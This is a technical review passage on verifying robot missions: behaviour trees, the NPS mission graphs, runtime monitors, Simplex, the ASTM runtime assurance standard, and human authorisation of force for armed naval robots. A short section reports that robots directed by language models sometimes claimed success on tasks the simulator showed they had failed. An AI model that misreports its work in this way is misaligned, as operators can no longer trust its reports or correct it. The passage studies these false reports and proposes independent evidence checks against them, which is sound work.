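
*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) gives the example of a robot picking up a ball. On each tick, the behaviour tree checks whether the ball is close. The robot approaches the ball if it isn't close and grasps it once it is. If the ball rolls away before the grasp, the next tick can send the robot after it again, which an NPS mission graph without loops can't do.

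*Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) presents a convergence theorem that gives conditions under which a behaviour tree must succeed. The theorem divides the possible states of the robot and its surroundings into numbered operating regions, Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on, plus a success region S₀ and a failure region F₀. If the state can leave each region Ωᵢ only for S₀ or a higher-numbered region, and never stays in Ωᵢ forever, it must eventually reach S₀, because the region number can only rise and there are finitely many regions.

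This result guarantees that the mission succeeds, while the NPS ban on loops guarantees only that it ends, but it also needs stronger conditions. Someone has to show that each action moves the robot towards success, and a current that pushes the robot back from Ω₂ to Ω₁ would break the proof.

*An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) connects these results to an older method, sequential composition. Each controller has a domain of attraction, the set of starting states from which it reaches its goal. Engineers choose controllers so that each one ends inside the domain of the next, which is the rule Post₁ ⇒ Pre₂ stated in terms of regions of states. The result also covers some trees that contain controllers nobody can analyse directly, such as those trained by trial and error.

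*A safety lemma.* The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) shows how a trusted behaviour can protect a robot from an untrusted one. Suppose that behaviour T₁ keeps the robot safe, and that T₂, which does the task, runs only while T₁ reports success. Engineers first show that from any state within a distance d of its success region, T₁ brings the robot back in a finite time without touching the obstacle. If T₂ always changes the state by less than d in one step, or

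max ‖x − f₂(x)‖ < d,

then the combination never touches the obstacle, whatever else T₂ does. Here x is the current state and f₂(x) is the state one step later.

For example, suppose there are rocks at a depth of 60 m and a behaviour makes the robot climb whenever it is deeper than 50 m. If engineers show that the robot can always recover from 51 m without reaching the rocks, any search that changes the robot's depth by less than 1 m per step can run alongside this behaviour. A full treatment would include vertical speed in the state, because a robot diving fast can't start climbing at once.

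*Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018) applies the lemma to learned controllers. This helps an operator, who can trust the depth limit without having to trust the search. But the lemma doesn't show that the search will find anything, and it still depends on an accurate depth reading.

Two safety behaviours can also interfere with each other. In shallow water, a robot might climb away from the rocks, then dive to stay below a shipping lane, and repeat this until its battery runs out. *Combining Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Trees for Multi-Agent Underwater Coverage Missions* (2020) notes this risk of switching back and forth between objectives and offers a partial solution.

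New tools automate more of this work. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) check trees against temporal logic properties and generate robot code from the same description, which avoids one translation by hand. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) builds a tree to satisfy a specification that includes deadlines. At each step, the tree rules out actions that would take the robot outside a set of acceptable states. With either method, a mission can fail despite a correct proof if the model leaves out the sampler's need for a recent GPS fix.

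### Five steps at 99%

If each of the five goals in the search-and-sample mission succeeds 99% of the time, and the goals are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. For 20 goals it is about 82%.

The figure improves if no behaviour has failed a test. If P is the chance that all five behaviours succeed, the chance that every behaviour passes all 299 of its independent trials is P²⁹⁹, which is below 5% when P is below 99%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that P is at least 99%, provided that the mission resembles the trials.

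This condition often fails because the behaviours share a vehicle. A slow search uses charge that the robot needs for the trip home. Navigation error accumulates under water, so it affects the rendezvous more than the first search. A fouled sonar may spoil both searches.

If each of the five behaviours succeeded 99% of the time under mission conditions, the whole mission would succeed at least 95% of the time, even if failures shared causes, because the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the five 1% failure rates. The bigger danger is that the 99% came from separate trials, each with a full battery and a fresh position fix, which the last behaviours in the mission do not have.

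A fallback is much less reliable when it can fail for the same reason as the behaviour it replaces. If the searches of Area A and Area B each fail once in 100 attempts, independently, both will fail once in 10,000 missions. If every failure comes from the same fouled sonar, both will fail once in 100. A fallback that uses a different sensor is therefore more useful than one that repeats the same method. Engineers should also test whole missions, including the failure branches, as well as single behaviours.

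### When a failed behaviour reports success

The NPS group argues that an undetected fault in a search is less serious than it seems, because it is just one more reason for the goal to fail, and the mission graph has a branch for every failure.

This argument works well for failures that the robot reports, as long as the robot has done no damage first and can start the next goal from where it is. It doesn't work when the robot fails but reports success, because the mission then follows the success branch and the planners' fallback never runs. The same is true if the robot breaks a constraint without detecting it.

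Suppose a sampler works in 900 of 1,000 attempts, and the robot recognises 80 of the 100 failures. The robot will report success 920 times, and 20 of those reports will be false. The logs will show 80 uses of the failure branch but won't reveal the other 20 failures.

Even a search that works as specified can mislead people. The NPS group's detailed orders for Area A asked for a 0.8 probability of detection, so the robot may miss a target one time in five. If a later goal depends on Area A being clear just because it has been searched, the mistake is in the orders.

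False reports are likely when a robot judges success from its own movements. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies this in a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one hand to the other or inserts a peg. The researchers varied the friction and the object's starting position, and let the controller run to the end. A simple check judged success from the robot's internal readings alone, while the simulator recorded the object's actual position. The study concerns cases where the check reported success but the object was in the wrong place. A water sampler that reports success because its valve has closed has the same weakness, since the bottle may still be empty.

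*From Language to Action* (2026) reports a similar gap in robots directed by language models, which sometimes reported success on tasks that the simulator showed they had failed.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested the effect of such errors by deliberately corrupting a detector's answers. The detector decided when a learned robot controller had completed each command from a planner. An error rate of 10% did no harm, but at higher rates false reports of success sharply reduced performance, probably because the planner moved on too early.

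False reports of failure did less harm, but this may be because errors were independent from one check to the next, so a later check could correct an earlier one. The researchers warn that a real detector may repeat its mistake. A camera with a muddy lens, for example, could make the same error at every check. A mission graph may also tolerate fewer false successes than their planner did, because it has no way to return to a goal the robot wrongly reported as complete.

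The obvious remedy is to require separate evidence. In *RegenHarness* (2026), each step of a task lists its intended effect and the evidence needed to show it, and the next step can start only after the system accepts that evidence. For the sampler, the evidence could be the bottle's weight rather than the valve's position. If the original check misses 20% of failures and an independent check misses 10%, both will miss only 2%.

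*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes learned skills that both move the robot and predict their own effects. A planner can use the predictions to combine skills in new ways, and can change its plan when the predictions change. But when a skill may have failed, its own prediction is weaker evidence than a reading from a separate sensor.

### Building new behaviours from old ones

The NPS group also argues that engineers can treat a combination of behaviours as a new trusted behaviour once it has passed its tests. For example, they could test a search built from smaller moves, use it as one step in a mission, and perhaps later use the whole mission as a step in something larger.

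*Multiagent Mission Specification and Execution*, by MacKenzie, Arkin and Cameron, describes MissionLab, a system for designing robot missions developed at Georgia Tech in the 1990s. The system divides the work between people with different skills. Programmers who know the robot write primitive behaviours, such as moving towards a point. Other specialists join these into "assemblages", which the software treats as new behaviours and can store for reuse. A mission designer then connects the assemblages in a diagram, without needing to write code.

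In one of their examples, a robot looks for a drinks can, picks it up, looks for a recycling basket and drops the can in. If it loses the can, it returns to the previous step. The robot moves to a new step in response to what it perceives, such as a can or a basket. The mission contains loops and has no end, so in a competition the robots ran until someone switched them off. The NPS ban on loops would exclude this mission, although going back to try again is clearly useful to this robot.

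Reusing a tested combination of behaviours is sensible only if the tests support the new use. The NPS group's keyboard tests of a search made of smaller moves checked its branches but did not measure how often a vehicle would find its target, so the search still needed its own contract and trials as a new behaviour.

In its discussion of software agents, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) says that anyone who reuses a verified module has to preserve the conditions under which it was verified, and that a combination of modules may need further proof. A planner who widens the lanes in a tested search from 50 m to 100 m has changed those conditions, even though the code is the same.

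Updating a behaviour causes a similar problem. According to *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026), earlier methods for combining learned skills assume that the skills never change once built. But a new version of a search behaviour may do better on its own tests and still leave the robot in a state the next behaviour can't start from. Engineers therefore need a record of which combinations use each behaviour, so they know what to retest when one changes.

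### Predicting whether a whole mission will succeed

Running 299 sea trials of every new mission is impractical. VIPARS, a tool developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Fordham University, estimates a MissionLab mission's chance of success before the robot leaves. *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions*, by O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues, describes how the tool automatically translates the mission and combines it with models of the robot and its environment to give the user this probability.

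The designer draws the mission in MissionLab and chooses ready-made models of the robot, its sensors and the place where it will work. The designer also sets a standard for success, such as finishing within a distance R of the goal and within a time T. VIPARS then calculates

P(r ≤ R and t ≤ T),

where r is the robot's final distance from the goal and t is the time it takes.

The software works out how one cycle of sensing and moving changes each quantity in the model, including the robot's position. It applies that change repeatedly to a whole distribution of possible positions instead of simulating one run at a time. It tracks possible positions close to an obstacle separately, because only a robot in those positions would turn away.

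The researchers compared the predictions with real runs of wheeled robots, mostly indoors. In the two-robot mission, the robots took turns moving through a space with obstacles whose positions were uncertain.

| Mission | Real runs | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot follows five waypoints into a building | 40 | 72% | 70% |
| One robot finds a red bucket in a room within 60 seconds | 106 | 85% | 83% |
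| Two robots move past obstacles, with limits at the edge of the "high confidence" range | 100 | 100% | 99% |
| One robot follows waypoints using a map, with a limit of 415 seconds | 50 | 18% | 76% |

The predictions for the waypoint and bucket missions are very close, but the samples are small. With 28 successes in 40 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%. The waypoint prediction is the product of the chances of reaching each point (91%, 99%, 81%, 99% and 99%). The model correctly gave the third waypoint the lowest chance, and most of the real failures happened near there, where the robot got stuck at a corner. But the model contained no walls, so it could not have represented this kind of failure, and the close match may be partly luck.

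The prediction for the 415-second mission is the clearest failure. An operator who trusted the predicted 18% chance of success would have cancelled a mission that succeeded about three times in four. Another prediction might be too high. Lyons and colleagues found the large errors in what they call the uncertain region, where the predicted probability is between 0 and 1. Near a deadline, a small error in the predicted travel time can greatly change the predicted chance of success.

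Lyons and colleagues therefore advise designers to avoid missions in the uncertain region. A designer could allow more time or use a different robot until the prediction reaches 100%. This is good advice, although 100% overstates the real robot's reliability. With one failure in about 100 runs, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above about 95%.

VIPARS would need new models before it could help with an underwater mission, because the researchers calibrated it with measurements of a particular wheeled robot. An underwater vehicle has to deal with currents, sonar and hours without a position fix. The designer also has to choose the right standard for success, since a robot can pass too close to a ship and still reach its goal on time. The operator would therefore want a separate probability of meeting each important constraint.

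VIPARS is probably most useful for finding weak points while there is still time to change the mission. In one case, the researchers used it to check whether a robot could follow its route using only its wheel sensors, without a map. VIPARS predicted that the robot would always collide with something, but when they moved the final waypoints by 15 cm, it predicted success. They didn't test either version on a real robot. Still, few operators would consider 15 cm an important change, which is a good reason to repeat the prediction whenever someone edits a route.

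## Checking the constraints while the mission runs

Tests before launch can show that a search behaviour works, but not whether a fishing boat will cross Area A during the search. The robot has to detect the boat and respond before breaking a constraint. Researchers understand quite well when a robot should abandon a task to stay within its limits, but they have much less evidence about how often real monitors miss a violation or stop a robot unnecessarily.

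### The monitoring loop

One of the NPS constraints keeps the robot at least 1,000 m from any ship it has detected. To enforce it, a runtime monitor has to repeat five steps, perhaps once a second:

1. **Sense.** The robot's sonar picks up a ship.
2. **Estimate the state.** Software combines several readings into an estimate of the ship's distance, course and speed.
3. **Evaluate the constraint.** The monitor compares the distance with 1,000 m.
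4. **Predict.** It calculates where the ship and the robot could be over the next few minutes.
5. **Switch.** If the robot will soon be too close, it drops its goal and starts the fallback.

An error in the second step affects all the later ones. If the distance estimate can be wrong by 200 m, the monitor should treat every ship as 200 m closer than estimated.

The 2012 program checked the ethical constraints only once for each goal, before starting it. A ship travelling at 10 m/s (about 19 knots) covers 5,000 m in 500 seconds, so during a three-hour search it could come from beyond sensor range and pass over the robot in under nine minutes, before the program checked again.

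Brutzman and colleagues admitted in that paper that a robot's answers would not be as good as a person's. They expected any improvement to come at the tactical level, without changes to the mission orders, and they were mostly right. In the 2017 version, the tactical level monitors the constraints throughout a goal, including during every small move within a search, and the only change to the orders was a third branch.

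"Continuous" checking means frequent checking. A ship moving at 10 m/s travels 10 m between checks if they run every second, and 600 m if they run every minute.

### How much warning the robot needs

A monitor that only compares the current distance with 1,000 m raises its first alarm after the robot has broken the constraint. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes monitors that use only past measurements from predictive ones, which also forecast what the robot will do. The NPS group's "constraint" outcome is supposed to end a goal before the violation, so it needs a predictive monitor.

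If a ship is d metres away and closing at v metres per second, the time left is

t = (d − 1,000) / v.

At 10 m/s, a robot that detects the ship at 5,000 m has 400 seconds, and one that detects it at 1,500 m has 50 seconds.

Whether that is enough depends on what the robot can do in the time. Suppose the ship is heading straight for a robot whose top speed is 2 m/s. The robot can't outrun the ship, but it can move aside. If it turns at once onto the best course, its distance from the ship at the closest point will be

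d × (robot's speed / ship's speed).

From 5,000 m this gives 5,000 × 2/10 = 1,000 m, so the robot can only just keep to the constraint. From 1,500 m it gives 300 m, so the robot was certain to break the constraint from the moment it detected the ship, even though it had 50 seconds left.

For this robot, then, a violation is imminent as soon as such a ship comes within 5,000 m. Each 10 seconds of delay lets the ship come 100 m closer and reduces the clearance by another 20 m. The NPS constraint that requires detection at 5,000 m leaves no margin. Diving would probably prevent a collision, but the rule about detected ships has no exception for depth.

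The monitor also needs an assumption about how ships will move. It will miss a late turn towards the robot if it assumes that every ship holds its course, but if it assumes that any ship might turn, it will interrupt the search because of ships that would have passed 3 km away. The operator should know which assumption the monitor uses, because the choice affects safety and the chance of finishing the mission.

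*Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) compares the two kinds of monitor on a robot patrolling a maze divided into ten parts. The robot had to keep its uncertainty about each part below a limit. When it loitered in one region and neglected two others, the predictive monitor warned well before the uncertainty reached the limit, while a monitor that checked only the limit reacted at that point or later. The predictive monitor gave no false alerts, but the researchers ran only three trials of each configuration. The problem was also easier than avoiding ships, because the outcome depended mainly on the robot's own movements.

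### Requirements that no monitor can settle

A monitor has only a finite record of events. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes three verdicts that it can give on a requirement: satisfied, violated, or not enough information yet. For some requirements, the monitor can only ever give the third verdict.

| Requirement | What a finite record can settle |
|---|---|
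| Always stay 1,000 m from ships | That the robot has broken it, but not that it never will |
| Surface eventually | That the robot has done it, but not that it never will |
| Keep returning to every area forever | Nothing |

A requirement is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite series of further events would show that it has been met or violated. The requirements to stay away from ships and to surface are both monitorable. The requirement to keep returning forever is not, because a robot that has visited every area a hundred times may still stop, and one that has neglected an area for a week may still go back.

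Engineers do write requirements of this kind. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patrol drone that must visit every surveillance point infinitely often. Adding a deadline makes the requirement checkable during the mission, because a monitor can detect that the drone has not visited a point for 20 minutes. Planners should also add deadlines where mission orders use words such as "eventually". The NPS group's time-outs already limit the time allowed for each goal.

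A monitor also needs access to the relevant information. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), the monitors of an inspection robot needed data on which waypoint the control software had recorded as reached. The software did not publish this information until the researchers modified it. A *canIdentify* link in the NPS ontology should therefore mean that the monitor receives the data, not just that the vehicle carries a suitable sensor.

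### The Simplex design

The Simplex design is a general method for deciding when to switch to a fallback. Desai and colleagues describe its three parts. An advanced controller does the task well, but nobody has proved it safe. Engineers have certified that a second, safe controller keeps the robot within a safe region, though it is slower or less capable. A decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller to use.

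If the interval between checks is Δ, the module switches to the safe controller when

Reach(s, *, 2Δ) ⊄ φ_safe.

Here, s is the current state, φ_safe is the safe region, and Reach(s, *, 2Δ) is the set of states the robot could reach within 2Δ, whatever commands it received. The module looks two intervals ahead because one interval could pass before the next check, and the safe controller then needs time to act.

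Desai and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe region if the software runs on schedule and two other conditions hold. The safe controller must be able to keep the robot in the safe region from any point inside it. The advanced controller must regain control only in a smaller region, from which no command could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The safe region is therefore smaller than the region where the robot still satisfies its constraint. A robot 1,500 m from an oncoming ship satisfies the 1,000 m rule, but no controller can keep it from breaking the rule, so it is already outside the safe region.

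The drone in the paper lands if its battery charge, minus the most it could use in two intervals (2Δ), is less than it needs for landing. Under the same rule, if an underwater robot needed 30% of its charge to get home and could use at most 2% in two intervals, the module would send it home when its charge fell below 32%.

The researchers tested a drone with three such modules in 104 hours of simulated flight, over about 1,500 km. The safe controllers took over from the advanced ones 109 times to prevent a possible failure, and the advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. In a separate comparison, the drone took an average of 14 seconds to fly a short route with this protection, against 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone and 24 seconds with the safe one alone.

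But the drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each case, the decision module had correctly switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run it soon enough. The proof was sound, but it assumed timing that the operating system did not deliver. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these crashes. Their test also assumed accurate position estimates, stationary obstacles and no wind.

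In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the robot's software works out and stores a sequence of recovery commands at every step. If it later fails to find a new sequence, it follows the stored one to a state where a backup controller can take over.

### A test on a fighter jet

The best evidence from a real vehicle comes from an F-16 modified for research. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted it with software that adjusts the pilot's commands near a limit. Suppose h(x) is positive while the aircraft is within its limits in state x, and h_b(x) is zero or more in a small set of states, such as level flight, where a backup manoeuvre can keep it safe indefinitely. Let φ_b(θ, x) be the state the aircraft would reach by following the backup manoeuvre for θ seconds. The software calculates

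h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }.

The value h_I is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it started the backup manoeuvre now and followed it for T seconds. While h_I is at or above zero, the manoeuvre would still keep the aircraft safe. As h_I approaches zero, the software blends more of the manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, so control does not change suddenly.

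In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that the method works on a fast vehicle whose motion engineers can model well. However, the software was supervising a human pilot, and the tests did not cover constraints that depend on predicting what others will do, such as keeping a distance from ships.

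### The aircraft standard

The standards organisation ASTM International has published guidance on this kind of design for unmanned aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which ASTM lists as active, covers aircraft that use functions, such as machine learning, that have not gone through the usual aviation assurance. Underwater robots could use the same structure, although the standard does not cover them.

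The standard sets two boundaries. The outer one, the predefined bounds, is the limit the aircraft must not exceed. The inner one, the trigger threshold, is where a safety monitor switches control to a recovery function. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch control and recover. The 1,000 m rule is an outer boundary. For the slow robot above, the inner boundary would have to be at least 5,000 m from a ship heading towards the robot.

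The recovery function may return the aircraft to normal operation or hold it between the two boundaries. It may also fail to keep the aircraft within the outer boundary, which counts as a failure of the whole safety system.

The standard also defines where the system gives protection at all:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

D_M is the set of conditions in which engineers have assured that the monitors can detect trouble, and D_RF is the set in which a recovery function can deal with it. The robot is protected only where the two sets overlap, and ASTM requires designers to use the system only there. For example, a robot that can detect a ship at 1,500 m but can't get out of the ship's way is not protected.

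An unreliable monitor would defeat the purpose of the design. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that the monitor needs a higher level of assurance than the function it watches. This is feasible when the monitor only has to compare a depth reading with a limit, but much harder when it needs machine learning to recognise a ship.

The NPS mission graph has no direct equivalent of the recovery function. If the search of Area A ends because of a constraint, the graph sends the robot to the rendezvous. This gives the robot a destination for the next few hours but no way to avoid the ship in the next 50 seconds, and the route might take it across the ship's path. The tactical level therefore needs a tested evasive manoeuvre that it can start immediately, before the strategic level moves to the next goal.

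### When the fallback also breaks a constraint

In one of the NPS group's 2017 rehearsals, the search of Area A ends on a constraint, so the robot starts the rendezvous. That also ends on a constraint, so the robot starts to return to base. The return ends on a constraint too, and the program prints "Mission Abort!". As in the 2012 orders, the abort has no command attached.

This could easily happen at sea. The NPS constraint that the robot must be able to detect ships applies to the whole mission. If the robot's only ship detector fails during the search, switching to another goal would not help, because the rendezvous and the trip home need the same detector. The robot would run through all three constraint branches in a few seconds and abort.

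Software could find this problem before launch. In the notation of the Mission Execution Automaton, τ(g) is the set of constraints on goal g, and δ(g, constraint) is the next goal after g ends on a constraint. If a constraint c belongs to both

τ(g) and τ(δ(g, constraint)),

then a lasting breach of c will also stop the fallback. The planners can then choose a different fallback for that case, or decide that the trip home may go ahead without the detector.

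Each option for a robot without a ship detector has a drawback. It could surface and call for help, but it might come up under a ship. It could wait at a safe depth, but its battery will run out. It could go home deep enough to pass beneath ships, but its orders forbid that trip without a detector. The planners should rank these actions in advance and give the operator the ranking to approve as part of the mission.

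The aircraft standard also requires a priority scheme where there are several recovery functions, and suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. This goes further than the NPS approach if the software has to estimate the risks during the mission, because the operator may be unable to foresee the choice. A fixed order is easier to approve, but may suit the actual situation less well.

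Two fallbacks can also interfere with each other, as safety behaviours can in a behaviour tree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating switching across several modules is difficult and leave it for future work.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's group applied run-time checks to a single kind of action, the use of lethal force. Their ethical governor sits between a robot's controller and its weapons, and checks each proposed attack before it happens. Let F be the set of active prohibitions and O the set of active obligations. The governor lets an attack a go forward only if

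no prohibition in F applies to a, and at least one obligation in O applies to a.

The governor therefore stops an attack that is allowed but not required. The prohibitions come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and the obligations come from the rules of engagement. The design assumes that the robot has authority to use force, that it has identified the target with enough certainty, and that somebody has accepted responsibility.

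If an attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination expected to do the least harm to civilians and buildings. It then checks that harm against a table of five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. At the second-lowest level of necessity, for example, the governor permits only low collateral damage or none.

The group demonstrated this around 2009 with a simulated aircraft in MissionLab. They set its controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the constraints prohibited attacking near cultural sites.

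In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The rules of engagement required an attack on the convoy. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, although it could have killed the people in the taxi.

The aircraft, targets and explosions were simulated, and the researchers describe the weapon statistics and the table of acceptable harm as hypothetical. They also assumed that a robot could tell combatants from civilians and report how certain it was. The logic gave the intended answers in two scenarios, but the demonstration does not show that a real aircraft would recognise a funeral or that the table reflects the law of proportionality.

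Checking before the action makes sense for a weapon, because nobody can call back a bomb once it is released. The governor also has a simple fallback, which is not to fire. A robot in the path of a ship can't fall back on doing nothing, because that would also break its constraint.

### How well monitors do in tests

*RoboMonitor* (2026) tests a learned monitor that watches a robot's work and triggers a prepared recovery when something goes wrong. The tests used a simulated robot sorting items into a toolbox and a real one packing reels.

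| | Simulated sorting | Real packing |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures during the task | 12 | 18 |
| Failures detected | 11 | 15 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 | 13 |
| Trials completed | 39 | 35 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |

On the real robot, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 72% of all its failures. These results are encouraging for a packing line, where a person can fix the rest, but they would be poor for a robot that has to avoid ships. The sample is also small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. The 40 real trials without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 7% per trial.

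Monitors also take up computing time. *RoboMonitor* needs 180 to 200 milliseconds per check, while the maze monitor takes 0.3 milliseconds per step. Either would be fast enough for a ship 50 seconds away, but not necessarily for a robot arm about to hit someone. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) advises engineers to decide how much extra load they can accept before choosing a monitoring method.

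Several studies have found that monitoring adds almost no load, but their monitors did not intervene, and an NPS robot needs a monitor that can stop a goal. In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), the overhead stayed nearly constant as a simulated inspection mission grew longer. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* reports negligible overhead for ROSMonitoring, a tool that checks messages between parts of a robot's software, as long as it only detects failures. A tool based on Copilot, another monitoring system, can report violations but can't block the messages that cause them.

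The order in which messages arrive can matter more than the load. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues tested a new version of ROSMonitoring on a drone's battery system. One part of the system reports the charge, and another uses it to set a status such as "critical". Messages on different channels can arrive out of order, so the monitor sometimes received a status before the battery reading that justified it. It then reported a violation that had not happened. Such errors were frequent in every run.

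The new version can put messages back in order, and it gave no wrong verdicts when it did so. But it releases a message only when it has at least one waiting from every channel. One channel was silent until the battery fell to 40%, so messages on the others piled up. The researchers recommend ordering for safety-critical systems in which speed is not paramount. Avoiding a ship is both safety-critical and urgent, so the monitor would need a limit on how long it waits. The researchers plan to add one, but warn that it could let some messages through in the wrong order.

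### False alarms over a long mission

A rate of false alarms that seems tiny can spoil a long mission. Suppose a monitor checks a constraint once a second and gives a false alarm in one check out of 100,000, with each check independent of the others. In a day it makes 86,400 checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^86,400 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.864) ≈ 58%.

Over three days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 93%. To keep that chance to 1% a day, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 8.6 million checks.

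Most alarms may then be false. If a ship threatens the robot once in ten days and the monitor catches 95% of such ships, it will give about 0.95 correct alarms and 8.6 false ones in that time, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

Real checks are not independent. A false echo lasting ten seconds can affect ten checks in a row but causes only one needless stop. If false alarms always came in groups of ten, at the same overall rate, the chance of at least one needless stop in a day would fall to about 8%.

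One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row before acting. If errors are independent, this almost eliminates false alarms, and the two extra seconds reduce the robot's clearance by only 4 m in the earlier example. It does little to prevent false alarms from an echo that lasts ten seconds, and it makes the monitor more likely to miss a ship that it detects only intermittently. ASTM leaves this trade-off to the designer, who should set the threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate and write that rate into the specification.

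False alarms are more disruptive in an NPS mission than in a Simplex design. A Simplex module can return control to the advanced controller once the danger has passed, so the drone continues its route. In the search-and-sample mission, one false alarm in Area A sends the robot to the rendezvous, and it does not return to finish the search. Planners could avoid this by including the evasive manoeuvre in the search behaviour, which would report "constraint" only if the robot could not safely resume. The operator would need to approve this, because the robot would then stay in an area where it had just met a ship.

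*RESCUE* (2026) argues that engineers should evaluate a monitor together with the response it triggers. An alarm is useful only if the response can still work and is worthwhile given how often real failures happen. It also recommends using the false-alarm rate measured on new runs, not the rate the designers aimed for. Its experiments were in simulation, and all 262 failures were tasks that ran out of time, so the results do not show how a monitor would perform in a collision.

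## When the sensors or the orders are wrong about the world

A monitor can only compare sensor readings with limits planners have written down. If a reading is false, or the planners did not anticipate the situation, a robot can follow its orders exactly and still kill someone. The NPS group explored this problem with four naval missions, the last involving deception. It also suggested that its approach might have prevented deaths in recent aircraft and self-driving car accidents. The accidents are a harder test than the missions because the group did not design them.

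### Four missions and four levels

Brutzman and colleagues arranged the missions by difficulty in their 2020 report. Brutzman and McGhee (2019) drew them step by step in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*.

In the sailor-overboard mission, a flying or surface robot goes to the sailor's last known position, searches if necessary, and watches the sailor until rescuers arrive. It works close to the ship, so the crew can take manual control or order it to keep clear.

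In the lifeboat mission, the robot finds a drifting lifeboat over the horizon, follows it and reports its position. The robot may lose contact with the ship, so the commander decides in advance what it should do by default. When fuel runs low, the robot may land on or attach itself to the lifeboat and act as a beacon until its power runs out.

In the pirate mission, an armed robot catches up with a merchant ship that pirates are trying to seize. The robot photographs and classifies the vessels nearby, asks people to confirm the classifications, and warns the pirates by loudspeaker, lights, siren and radio. A human commander controls each escalation and must authorise lethal force. The planners must also decide whether a robot that is low on ammunition should hold some in reserve or fight to the finish.

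The authors drew four levels of qualification from these missions.

| Level | Mission | What a qualified robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Sailor overboard | Help to save lives in close coordination with the commander |
| 2. Intermediate | Lifeboat tracking | Help to save lives far from the commander |
| 3. Advanced | Pirate attack | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout |
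| 4. Operational standard | Hospital ship | Use either kind of force despite deception, after a human has confirmed the target's identity and authorised an attack |

This is a reasonable order for training and testing robots, but the line between the third and fourth levels is questionable. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that the pirate mission leaves out jamming and deception by an opponent. Real pirates can fly a false flag or fake a distress call, so an armed robot should probably reach the fourth level before it encounters them.

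### The hospital ship, step by step

In the opponent's seven-step plan, agents find and study a hospital ship, slip into the harbour, secretly board the ship and attach devices that imitate a warship's electronic signals. They then withdraw to a safe distance, switch the devices on, watch what the defending robots do, and escape.

The defenders have a swarm of armed robots in port. The table compares the swarm's two sets of orders, using the step numbers from the diagrams.

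| Stage | Orders without constraints | Orders with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Set the signal strength that triggers a response and enable the swarm (11, 12) | The same (21, 22) |
| Detect | Receive signals above the threshold (13) | The same (23) |
| Approach | Move towards the source (14) | The same (24) |
| Identify | No step | Classify the source as friend, foe, neutral or unknown (25) |
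| Confirm | No step | Ask a person to confirm the counterattack (26) |
| Act | Attack, damaging or sinking the hospital ship (17) | If the person refuses, call off the attack, alert all defenders and search for intruders (36, 37); if the person agrees, attack (27) |

The attack stops at step 26, when the person refuses permission. Identification at step 25 gives the person a reason to refuse, but the swarm holds fire because it lacks permission.

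However, the orders without constraints also include permission. The diagram labels their attack step "lethal force authorized", so someone must have authorized it beforehand. The constrained orders are safer because a person decides after the signals appear, when there is a particular ship to look at.

### If contact is lost or the person is deceived

Brutzman and colleagues let a commander authorise lethal force either in real time or in advance. If authorisation must come in real time and the link fails, the safest rule is to treat silence as a refusal, but an opponent could then disable the defence by jamming the link. If the commander authorises force in advance, jamming no longer has this effect, but there is no human check and the decision depends entirely on the robots' own identification at step 25.

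Unlike the lifeboat and pirate diagrams, the hospital-ship diagram has no branch for lost communications, so it does not specify what the swarm should do if nobody answers at step 26.

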